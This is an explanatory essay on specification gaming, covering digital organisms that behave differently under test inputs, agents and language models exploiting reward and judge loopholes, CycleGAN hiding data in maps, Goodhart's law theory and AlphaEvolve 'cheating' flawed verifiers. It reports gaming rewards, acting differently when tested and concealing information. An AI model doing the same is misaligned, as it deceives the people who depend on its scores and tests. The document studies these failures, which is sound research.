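Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. His system had no fitness formula. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and those that copied faster left more offspring. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without the effect of faster copying. So whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

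The copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead, though the organisms needed no notion of a test or a predator. The procedure removed every mutant that copied quickly in the test, so a mutant that copied quickly in normal conditions but stopped on the test inputs survived and left more offspring than the rest.

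Ofria next tested the organisms with random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the normal environment. This helped, but the rates still rose because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it and its unmutated offspring could benefit from the task afterwards.

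More tests of the same kind would not fully solve this problem. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts. One that performs it a tenth of the time would pass them about 35% of the time, although it would also gain less. Ofria finally succeeded by dropping the one-off test and tracking copying rates along each line of descent instead. As the system ran, he removed any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

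### When too few rules are enough

One evolved solution to the multiplexer task looked like specification gaming but was correct. Babak Hodjat was using the task to test EC-Star, a platform that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, and the search evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested a solution on every possible input and found that all its answers were right.

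The explanation was the order in which the system evaluated the rules. The collection does not list the evolved rules, but the 6-bit multiplexer can illustrate the effect. Instead of the eight rules that work in any order, a system that uses the first matching rule, as GAssist does, needs only four and a default:

1. `001###:1`
2. `01#1##:1`
3. `10##1#:1`
4. `11###1:1`
5. `######:0` (the default)

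Because the default rule comes last, it applies only when no earlier rule has matched, a condition that is not written in the rule itself. That leaves 32 inputs, and the right answer for all of them is 0. If the default came first, it would answer every input, and the set would get 32 wrong.

Evaluating rules in order can shorten other rules as well. On its own, the rule `##1###:1` is wrong on 12 of the 32 inputs it matches, but it is always right if earlier rules have already handled every input with the address 01, 10 or 11. *EVOTER* (2022) also evolves rule sets, evaluates their conditions in order, and adds a default rule at the end.

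The EC-Star result and GenProg's empty list both looked too simple to be right. Checking them against the intended goal told them apart. A multiplexer solution can be checked on every possible input, because even the 11-bit version has only 2,048, but nobody can test a sorting program on every possible list or a braking system on every possible landing.

Even a correct solution may depend on conditions that its designer has not stated. The five rules above would fail in a system that gave every matching rule one vote. For the input 001000, the first rule would vote for 1 and the default for 0, leaving a tie. Adrian Thompson found a more extreme dependence when he evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on peculiarities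 of that particular chip. It performed worse when he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit. Thompson could use it as a single device, but he could not manufacture others from the same design and expect them to work.

### Does the pattern extend beyond evolution?

A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), presents 26 accounts of work by more than 100 researchers across machine learning. Sixteen are newly documented and come first-hand from the scientists involved. The other ten come from public interviews, publications and similar sources, and in some cases the compilers contacted the researchers for details. The collection mostly excludes staged tests of whether an AI system will deceive or threaten someone, and concentrates on surprises in research that had another purpose.

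The sequel separates faults in the reward from faults in the environment, meaning the simulator or other setting in which a system learns, though it treats the boundary as fuzzy because the two together define the task. Most of the cases come from methods other than evolutionary search. Several involve *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In one well-known example, researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

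Other cases of the same kind include the following:

| Task | What earned reward | What training produced | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object with a robot hand | A person's judgement of video clips | The hand moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to hold it | They added visual cues for depth |
| Fight battles in StarCraft II | Damage to enemy units and their shields | The agents let enemy shields recharge and then attacked them again | They patched the exploit |
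| Explore the world of Pokémon Red | Screens that looked new | The agent stayed near animated water and flowers | The developer raised the threshold for novelty |
| Hide from another team | Staying out of sight | The hiders ran away without end, carrying a wall | They enclosed the area and penalised leaving it |

The robot hand is the case most like GenProg's empty list, except that a person rather than a test suite scored the results. The person saw the scene from only one angle, so the reward depended on what was visible from there.

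A system can also earn a high score and miss its purpose without trial-and-error learning. Researchers trained CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that translates between two kinds of image, to turn aerial photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. Part of the score measured how well the final photograph matched the original. A plain map doesn't contain enough detail to recreate the photograph, so the system learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. In one example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph, although that part of the map looked plain grey.

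These cases support the sequel's claim that the problem is not unique to evolution. Evolutionary search, reinforcement learning and the training of CycleGAN alter their candidates in different ways, but all favour whatever raises the score. The sequel has no clear counterpart to Ofria's organisms. The closest case it describes involves Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents and asked the model a question that only this sentence could answer. The model answered and added that someone might have inserted the sentence as a test. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that such a remark does not itself show exploitation.

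They also claim that *foundation models*, which learn from very large and broad collections of text or other data, do not remove the problem and can make it worse. The first part of the claim has good support. In one experiment, researchers used a language model's judgments of progress to build a reward for agents playing NetHack, a dungeon game. One agent, which was supposed to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, was recorded as succeeding in 40% of attempts, far more than expected. It had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. When a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's scoring code recorded a success.

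Earlier methods had not found this loophole, and the researchers speculated that the language model had led to more thorough exploration. In another of the sequel's examples, researchers trained agents on videos of people playing Minecraft and then rewarded them for obtaining certain items. A glitch could make an item appear in an agent's inventory that it had not made. The agent with broad training on human play exploited the glitch and failed to progress, but an agent with extra training on the first few minutes of play, when people make the basic tools, did not exploit it. More relevant knowledge seems to have protected the agent in this case. The sequel therefore gives good reason to expect specification gaming in foundation models, but weaker reason to think that they are more prone to it than earlier systems.

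It also includes a surprising result that, like the EC-Star rules, was valid. Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for quantum optics experiments that would entangle particles of light in complex ways. He believed the equipment he allowed it could produce entanglement of at most nine dimensions, but the program found an arrangement that produced ten. After days of discussion, he and his supervisor worked out that the arrangement used a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. The result led to new work in the field.

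### What collections of anecdotes can show

One confirmed case is enough to show that a particular score can reward a particular failure. Many of the accounts also give good evidence about the cause, because the researchers changed the suspected fault and the behaviour disappeared, which is a stronger test than a plausible explanation after the fact. For example, when Ellefsen and his colleagues randomised the order of food and poison, alternating between eating and not eating stopped working.

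Neither collection can show how often this happens. The 90 submissions could have come from a thousand searches, a rate of 9%, or from a million, a rate below one in ten thousand. Nobody knows how many searches went as planned, or how many researchers had a story and did not send it. The organisers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection, which favours striking cases. The sequel is not a fully independent check, since Lehman and Clune helped to lead the first collection and co-authored the second.

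Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise is common in evolutionary search, and they think its most frequent source is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select. Their long experience is some evidence for this, and publishing habits do hide such cases. But the number and variety of the stories would be much the same whether one search in ten went wrong or one in a thousand.

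The stories can also change in retelling. Dharna and colleagues recount the case of the organisms that stopped copying, but they credit it to a 2001 paper by Claus Wilke and colleagues, including Ofria. Their version ends when the organisms recognise the test and get past it. The original account goes on to describe the random inputs, the organisms that performed tasks only some of the time, and the method that finally worked.

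Both collections also contain only failures that somebody noticed, so they probably overstate how obvious specification gaming is. Krcah's creatures scored almost ten times as high as before, and Feldt's braking software was nearly perfect almost from the start. A creature that gained 5% by leaning slightly at the start of each trial might have gone unnoticed.

Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised by their results. This would supply the missing denominator, but it would measure surprise instead of failure. It would include the EC-Star rules, which were surprising but correct, and miss flawed results that looked normal.

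## When does harder selection make a wrong target worse?

A search selects harder when it tries more candidates or lets fewer of them breed. This raises the winning score, but the winner's *true value*, or how well it serves the intended goal, may rise, level off or fall. Which of these happens depends on how the score differs from the true value.

*Goodhart's law* is the usual name for the general warning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it "for control purposes". The more familiar version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why the relationship fails. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and count evolutionary selection among the pressures that can trigger them.

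### Four mechanisms

In *regressional* Goodhart, the score is the true value plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a search tests thousands of rules on three cases each. Many mediocre rules will get all three right by chance and rank above a rule that is right on 95 cases out of 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests this is the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of a rule's accuracy is 80% after three right out of three and 94% after 95 out of 100, which reverses the ranking.

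In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the search into a region where the score and the goal are no longer correlated. Suppose a rule's score on the 6-bit multiplexer is the number of right answers it gives. Among rules that are never wrong, `001000:1` scores 1, `0010##:1` scores 4 and `001###:1` scores 8, so a higher score means a more useful rule. But any rule that scores above 8 also gives some wrong answers, and the maximum of 32 goes to rules such as `######:1`, which gives the same answer to every input and is right half the time.

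*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the designer acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. In past projects, short rule sets may have done well on held-out cases because the problems were simple enough to be solved with few rules and few errors. On a difficult problem, a heavy size penalty shortens the rule set without making the problem simpler, so the errors remain or increase.

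The *adversarial* form needs another party with different goals. If a bank's rules approve applicants with high savings and applicants find this out, some may borrow money for a day to show a high balance. The rules then predict repayment less well, although the search has not changed. Candidate rule sets have no goals, so they cannot be that other party, but the search can still go wrong through the other three mechanisms, which need no opponent.

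### When the error is random noise

In the mildest case, the score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two parts contribute to the score in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it:

expected true value = score / 2

If their variances differ, the fraction is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the two variances. In the earlier coin-flip example, the true value did not vary, so the fraction was zero and selection gained nothing.

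The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 standard normal numbers averages about 2.5, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8. The best of a million scores about 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. The gap between score and true value grows from 1.8 to 3.4, which makes the score a more misleading estimate of the winner's value. But the winner is still almost twice as good, so a designer who cares only about the result should keep searching as long as the gain justifies the extra search.

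### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are much more common in a *heavy-tailed* distribution than in a normal one, because the chance of an error above some size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size grows. Suppose the true value is still standard normal, but the chance of an error larger than *x* is 1/*x*² for any *x* above 1. The best of 100 candidates then typically scores about 12 and has an average true value of about 0.3. The best of a million typically scores about 1,200 and has an average true value of about 0.003. The largest errors are now hundreds of points apart, while true values differ by only a few, so the winner's true value is, on average, close to that of a candidate picked at random.

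*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the score a candidate must reach eventually brings the average true value back to its level without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average instead grows without limit.

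Among the highest-scoring candidates, selection can even favour slightly worse ones. In the example, the expected true value of a high-scoring candidate is about 3 divided by its score, so it falls as the score rises. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, 2024) describes this pattern. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the paper finds a negative correlation between the measure and the goal among the top values of the measure.

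Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models. Developers often tune these with a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgements to score answers. To limit the damage from the reward model's errors, developers subtract from the score a penalty for *KL divergence*, which measures how far the tuned model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same.

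This penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a reward above a million once in a trillion attempts, as the 1/*x*² rule implies. If tuning raises that rate to once in 100,000, the average reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00016. The tuned model still behaves like the original almost all the time, so its answers are no better on average, despite the much higher reward.

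To see whether this is a practical problem, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched directly for high-reward sequences with a method for finding adversarial text. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is good evidence against extreme rewards in those two models, but weaker evidence that their errors are harmless, because the guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires the error to be independent of the true value. The researchers think this is probably false in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proposes a formal account that does not assume independence.

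A score with an upper limit, such as the share of right answers, rules out errors that grow without bound. It can still rank a useless rule set first, as it did with the one that flags no patients.

### When the score pays for a loophole

Selection is most harmful when candidates can raise the score by giving up true value. Suppose each candidate divides ten units of effort between quality *q* and a loophole *g*:

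- score = *q* + 3*g*
- true value = *q* − *g*

With all ten units on quality, the score and the true value are both 10. Each unit moved from quality to the loophole raises the score by 2 and lowers the true value by 2. The score is highest at *q* = 0 and *g* = 10, where it reaches 30 and the true value is −10. A search that finds the highest-scoring division of effort therefore finds the one with the lowest true value.

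A test on the starting population may not reveal this. If *q* and *g* vary independently there, the covariance between the score and the true value is the variance of *q* minus three times the variance of *g*. When few candidates use the loophole, *g* hardly varies and the covariance is positive. The designer would correctly find that, among the candidates tested, those with higher scores are generally better.

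In this example the loophole does direct harm, but a score can also cause harm by leaving something out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled a designer who values several features of the world but uses a score that depends on only some of them, when all the features must share limited resources. They found conditions under which optimising the score indefinitely drives the designer's utility arbitrarily low, because the optimiser keeps taking resources from the features the score omits. Kwa and colleagues cite this model as one reason to expect extreme optimisation of an imperfect score to lower the true value.

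For rule sets, the omitted feature might be readability. Early in a search, a better rule can replace a worse one without adding length, so accuracy improves without making the rules harder to read. Later, each extra right answer may require another rule. The argument depends on this trade-off, because improving the scored features would do no harm if it didn't make the omitted ones worse. For the loss to be unlimited, the omitted features must also be able to get worse without limit. A bank whose rules become unreadable loses the benefit of reading them, but that loss is limited.

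The harm may also appear only after the search has tried enough candidates. Suppose that, in the earlier case of normal errors, one candidate in 100,000 has a loophole that adds 20 to its score and makes its true value −10. A candidate with the loophole then beats any candidate without it.

| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one has the loophole | Winner's average true value without the loophole | Winner's average true value with the loophole possible |
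|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 3.1 | −5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 3.4 | −10.0 |

Trying more candidates improves the average result up to about 1,000, but at 100,000 it is usually harmful. A designer who tested the score only in small searches would probably see no failure. The calculation assumes that candidates are random and independent, but an evolutionary search breeds from its winners, so one candidate with the loophole can soon have many copies.

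### When is an imperfect score safe?

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues defined exactly what it means for a score to be impossible to game. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) restates the definition for a reward function *R*, a true reward *R*\* and a set of policies, where a policy is any way of choosing actions or answers. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if switching from some policy in the set to another raises the average reward under *R* and lowers it under *R*\*. Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*.

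This standard is very demanding when policies may choose at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that a pair of rewards is then unhackable only if one of them has the same average for every policy, or if both rank all policies identically. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs can exist even when the two rewards rank some policies differently.

A small example shows why randomness matters:

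| Rule set | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 6 |

If the designer must choose just one of A, B and C, a higher score always means a higher true value. But a policy that uses A 45% of the time and C 55% has an average score of 2.1 and an average true value of 3.75, so switching from B to this mixture raises the score and lowers the true value. To prevent this for every mixture, the true values would have to be spaced in the same proportions as the scores, which is a much stricter requirement than ranking the rule sets correctly.

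Whole-set evolution usually compares a finite number of fixed rule sets, so the stricter theorem does not apply directly. The designer would still need to know that no available rule set scores higher than another while having a lower true value, and checking this requires knowing the true values.

Selecting on a hackable score also doesn't necessarily do harm. When errors are independent and normal, the score misranks about one in four pairs of random candidates, so it is hackable, yet harder selection keeps improving the result. A score is hackable if any switch to a higher-scoring candidate makes the true result worse, but the designer needs to know whether the search is likely to make such a switch.

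### What experiments have measured

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents by reinforcement learning in four environments with misspecified rewards, including a traffic simulation. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of their neural networks or the length of their training. More capable agents often got a higher misspecified reward but a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, as one would expect if weaker agents could not find or carry out the exploit.

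Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the decline more systematically for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large reward model played the part of human judgement, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers selected or trained answers to score well on a small model and then checked them with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* answers, the curve had roughly the form

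true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the last *d* in the formula.

The mild case is close to this curve with *β* = 0. Picking the best of *n* gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.9 for the best of 100 and 3.6 for the best of a million. The corresponding true values, 1.8 and 3.4, are almost proportional to *d*. A positive *β* therefore indicates more harm than independent normal noise would cause.

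*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns against extrapolating its curves. The models it used were not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the curves may not hold for models that are. The experiments also used a large reward model in place of people, so they measured how far one model's judgements differed from another's.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) examined which fault the optimiser finds and when. They trained a small language model on maths problems, with another language model as the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The training method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to give those that score above the group's average.

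Before training, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 such patterns and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of answers per training step to get each pattern's *exposure*, the number of times per step it would earn a reward. The model began to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. A serious fault in the judge may therefore do little harm for a long time if the model seldom produces the answer that triggers it.

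Exploitation was more likely on hard questions. It occurred in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions where the researchers had added the patterns to earlier training data, and in none of the runs on easy ones. GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one answer in a group of eight earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.5, but if six do, each of the six gets about 0.5. On a hard question, an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded answer and so have a strong effect on the model.

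Lyu and colleagues had to add the patterns because the original model almost never produced them. It would have produced fewer than 0.03 rewarded answers containing them per step, whereas patterns that took hold had first been rewarded at least 234 times. At that starting rate, reaching 234 would take more than 7,800 steps, and their runs lasted 300. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which of the available loopholes takes hold, but not about how often models find loopholes without such help.

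Once an evolutionary search finds an exploit, selection can spread it quickly. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 runs in which a language model edited programs and an evaluator scored them. On a task that required scheduling 300 transactions, one search method appeared to do 5.06 times as well as independent sampling, but its winning program scheduled only three transactions. Among programs that scheduled all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as those programs. The method found the exploit early and with little computation, so a modestly shorter search might not have prevented it.

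### Do evolution strategies game rewards less?

These results raise the question of whether some optimisers are less likely than others to exploit a faulty score. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, make this claim for *evolution strategies* (ES), a family of methods from the 1970s that evolve lists of numbers. They used ES to tune all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. Each iteration makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then updates the model:

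*θ* ← *θ* + *α* × average of (*Zₙ* × *εₙ*)

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *εₙ* is the noise added to copy *n*, *Zₙ* is that copy's standardised reward, and *α* is the step size. The update moves the parameters towards noise that helped and away from noise that hurt. GRPO instead samples several answers from a single model and uses gradients to change its parameters.

To test for specification gaming, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer more briefly. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. It did not depend on whether the answer was correct, so any single character would earn full marks for "3 + 5 =". The researchers trained on only two prompts, tested on eight others, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

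GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when its KL penalty was zero or very small. ES never did, although it had no KL penalty. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the runs that did not game the reward.

| Method | Setting | Reward (1 is perfect) | KL divergence | Gaming in some runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | yes |
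| GRPO | penalty weight 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | yes |
| GRPO | penalty weight 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | no |
| GRPO | penalty weight 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | no |
| ES | noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | no |
| ES | noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | no |

Qiu and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that ES favours parameters whose neighbours also score well, so it should pass over a loophole that works only for very precise settings. For example, a single parameter might have a wide region that scores 2 and a spike that scores 10 but is only 0.01 wide, surrounded by settings that score 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 4% of the copies centred on the spike land in it, and the average score of all the copies is about 1.4, so ES would favour the wide region. The second explanation is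 that GRPO makes random choices at every word or symbol, which gives it more chances to produce a meaningless symbol that earns a reward. This fits the finding of Lyu and colleagues that a model must produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, although they did not test ES.

The protection described in the first explanation doesn't extend to loopholes that work across a wide range of parameters. A slightly shorter version of Sims's falling tower also falls and scores well. Many faults in a score are like this. For example, exploiting a rule such as "any one-character answer gets full marks" doesn't require precise parameters.

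A simpler possible explanation is that ES had not yet pushed the reward high enough to reach the loophole. On the scale that Qiu and colleagues used, a reward of 0 means that an answer's length is wrong by 2,000 characters and 1 means that it is exactly right, so the best ES average of 0.919 corresponds to an error of about 160 characters. A model that answered every test prompt with one meaningless symbol would be off by about two characters and score 0.999. Comparing the methods at the same high reward would help to show whether ES resists such solutions or had not yet reached them.

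However, ES can optimise well. On all seven models, it was more accurate than every reinforcement learning method tested on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. For one model with 3 billion parameters, ES reached 60.5% and the best alternative 43.8%. But the evidence on gaming comes from one model, one reward and twelve ES runs. If ES had a one-in-five chance of gaming the reward in each run, all twelve runs would still be clean about 7% of the time.

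Later work has disputed whether ES preserves a model's other abilities, but it has not repeated the test of gaming. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that ES moved models several orders of magnitude further from the original than GRPO did, and that performance on an earlier task fell as they moved. This is hard to reconcile with the low KL divergence of the ES models in the brevity test. But GRPO had a KL penalty in the forgetting study, which would have kept its models closer to the original. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) removed that penalty to compare the two methods more cleanly.

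Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets and found that ES largely preserved other abilities with suitable settings. They also found that GRPO narrowed the range of solutions. After training on school-level maths, GRPO models were less likely than the original models to find a right answer within 16 or 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons, while ES improved the average at both 16 and 32 attempts. However, a model that keeps a wider range of right answers may also keep a wider range of exploits.

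Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared reinforcement learning with a different kind of evolutionary search, which evolves prompts and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. They built 32 simulations of real regulations with later amendments removed, and counted how many of the original loopholes each method rediscovered in the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning found 61.25%, evolutionary search 53.44%, and sampling many answers 53.75%. Counting only the first strategy each method discovered, reinforcement learning matched 44.37% of the loopholes and evolutionary search 43.44%. The gap widened as the search continued, but this could be because changing the model's parameters is more powerful than changing its prompts, so it is not clear evidence that evolution is safer.

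## What changes when a language model writes the variations?

Random mutation works badly on long computer programs, because changing a character or swapping a fragment at random usually stops the program from running. A language model trained on code can make much larger changes and still leave a program that runs. It can replace random mutation while the rest of the loop stays the same. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this approach to *Evolution through Large Models*, by Joel Lehman and others.

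### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines. Its prompts contained little besides earlier solutions, and it used millions of answers from small language models. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it produced some of the first results on open problems from a system driven by a language model. It built record-sized *cap sets*, sets of grid points with no three in a line, and found better rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible.

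Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language, and thousands of answers are enough. The user provides an evaluator and a simple initial program, and marks the parts of the program that the search may change. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The system takes a parent program and several other good programs from its store.
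2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, and the user's description of the problem.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits to make a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and gives it one or more scores.
6. If the child is promising, the system adds it to the store.

Suppose the task is to fit four equal circles into a square with sides of 1. The program outputs the positions of the centres, and the evaluator computes the largest radius at which the circles neither overlap nor cross the edges. The initial program places each centre 0.3 from its two nearest sides, so neighbouring centres are 0.4 apart and the radius is 0.2. A language model that receives this program and its score might replace 0.3 with 0.25 and 0.7 with 0.75 throughout the code, which raises the radius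 to 0.25. Random changes to single characters would rarely make all these replacements together.

The search still has to keep its candidates varied, or the population will fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two methods AlphaEvolve can use for this. Island models divide the population into groups that evolve largely separately, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short program and the best long one.

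Variety also depends on which language models write the edits. The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve combined Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is faster and explores more ideas, with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which is more powerful and makes better suggestions (Google DeepMind, 2025). Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that also used cheap ones. They suggest that the cheap models' ideas were worse on average but more varied.

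The largest change from older searches is that a language model can write variations intended to raise the score. When Sims evolved his creatures, a random mutation could make a body taller or shorter, and only selection favoured the taller ones. AlphaEvolve's prompt includes the scores of earlier programs and an instruction to improve on them, so the language model can propose edits that it predicts will score well. The prompt also describes the problem, which gives the model some information about the intended goal, but selection uses only the scores.

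The evaluator stays fixed, as in the older searches. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Gergely Bérczi, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve explores constructions while a harness, the code that runs and scores each candidate, applies the same definition of success throughout. The mathematician must still design a harness whose scores reflect the intended mathematics. AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as how simple a program is, but that model may accept answers that a person would reject.

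### What the searches have found

The best-known result in Novikov and colleagues' paper is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method at two levels takes 49 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Anyone can check the method by expanding the algebra, without trusting the search. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

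Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried it on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. They usually ran it in *search mode*, where each program in the store is itself a search procedure. The evaluator runs the program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds. One slow, compute-heavy answer from a language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects that takes little compute.

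In *generalizer mode*, they instead asked for a program that works for every size of a problem. One such problem uses a grid with *p* positions in each direction, where *p* is a prime number and lines wrap around at the edges. A *Kakeya set* is a set of grid points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The evaluator scored each program by the average size of its sets over many large primes, after adjusting for the size of the grid. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

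¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms match the best earlier result, so the improvement is small.

The scores covered only the primes tested, so Georgiev and colleagues asked a second system, Deep Think, to prove that a construction worked for all the relevant primes. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer can check line by line. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

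Expert advice could change the result even when the scoring function stayed the same. In a related problem on a two-dimensional grid with *q* positions in each direction, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. After the researchers told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, it eventually found several constructions that did so. For *q* = 10,201, these quantities are about 94,000 and 1.03 million, ignoring constant factors. The evaluator would have scored the better sets higher from the start, but the language model proposed them only after the hint.

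### Flawed verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. In some experiments, the evaluator had to check a condition at infinitely many points, such as whether a function is never negative, but could test only finitely many. In others, it relied on a cheap language model whose answers were sometimes wrong.

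The function cos(20π*x*) shows how the first kind of fault works. If the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, it gets the value 1 every time. Halfway between these points the function is −1. A program that outputs this function passes the check, although the function is negative on half of the interval. A finer grid would catch this function, but one that oscillates faster could still pass.

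The researchers also had trouble with scores that gave too little guidance. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. They could have counted the cylinders that touched, but a score based on the distances between them worked faster and better. As in the earlier example of electricity peaks, a score that gives useful partial credit may also reward something slightly different from the intended goal.

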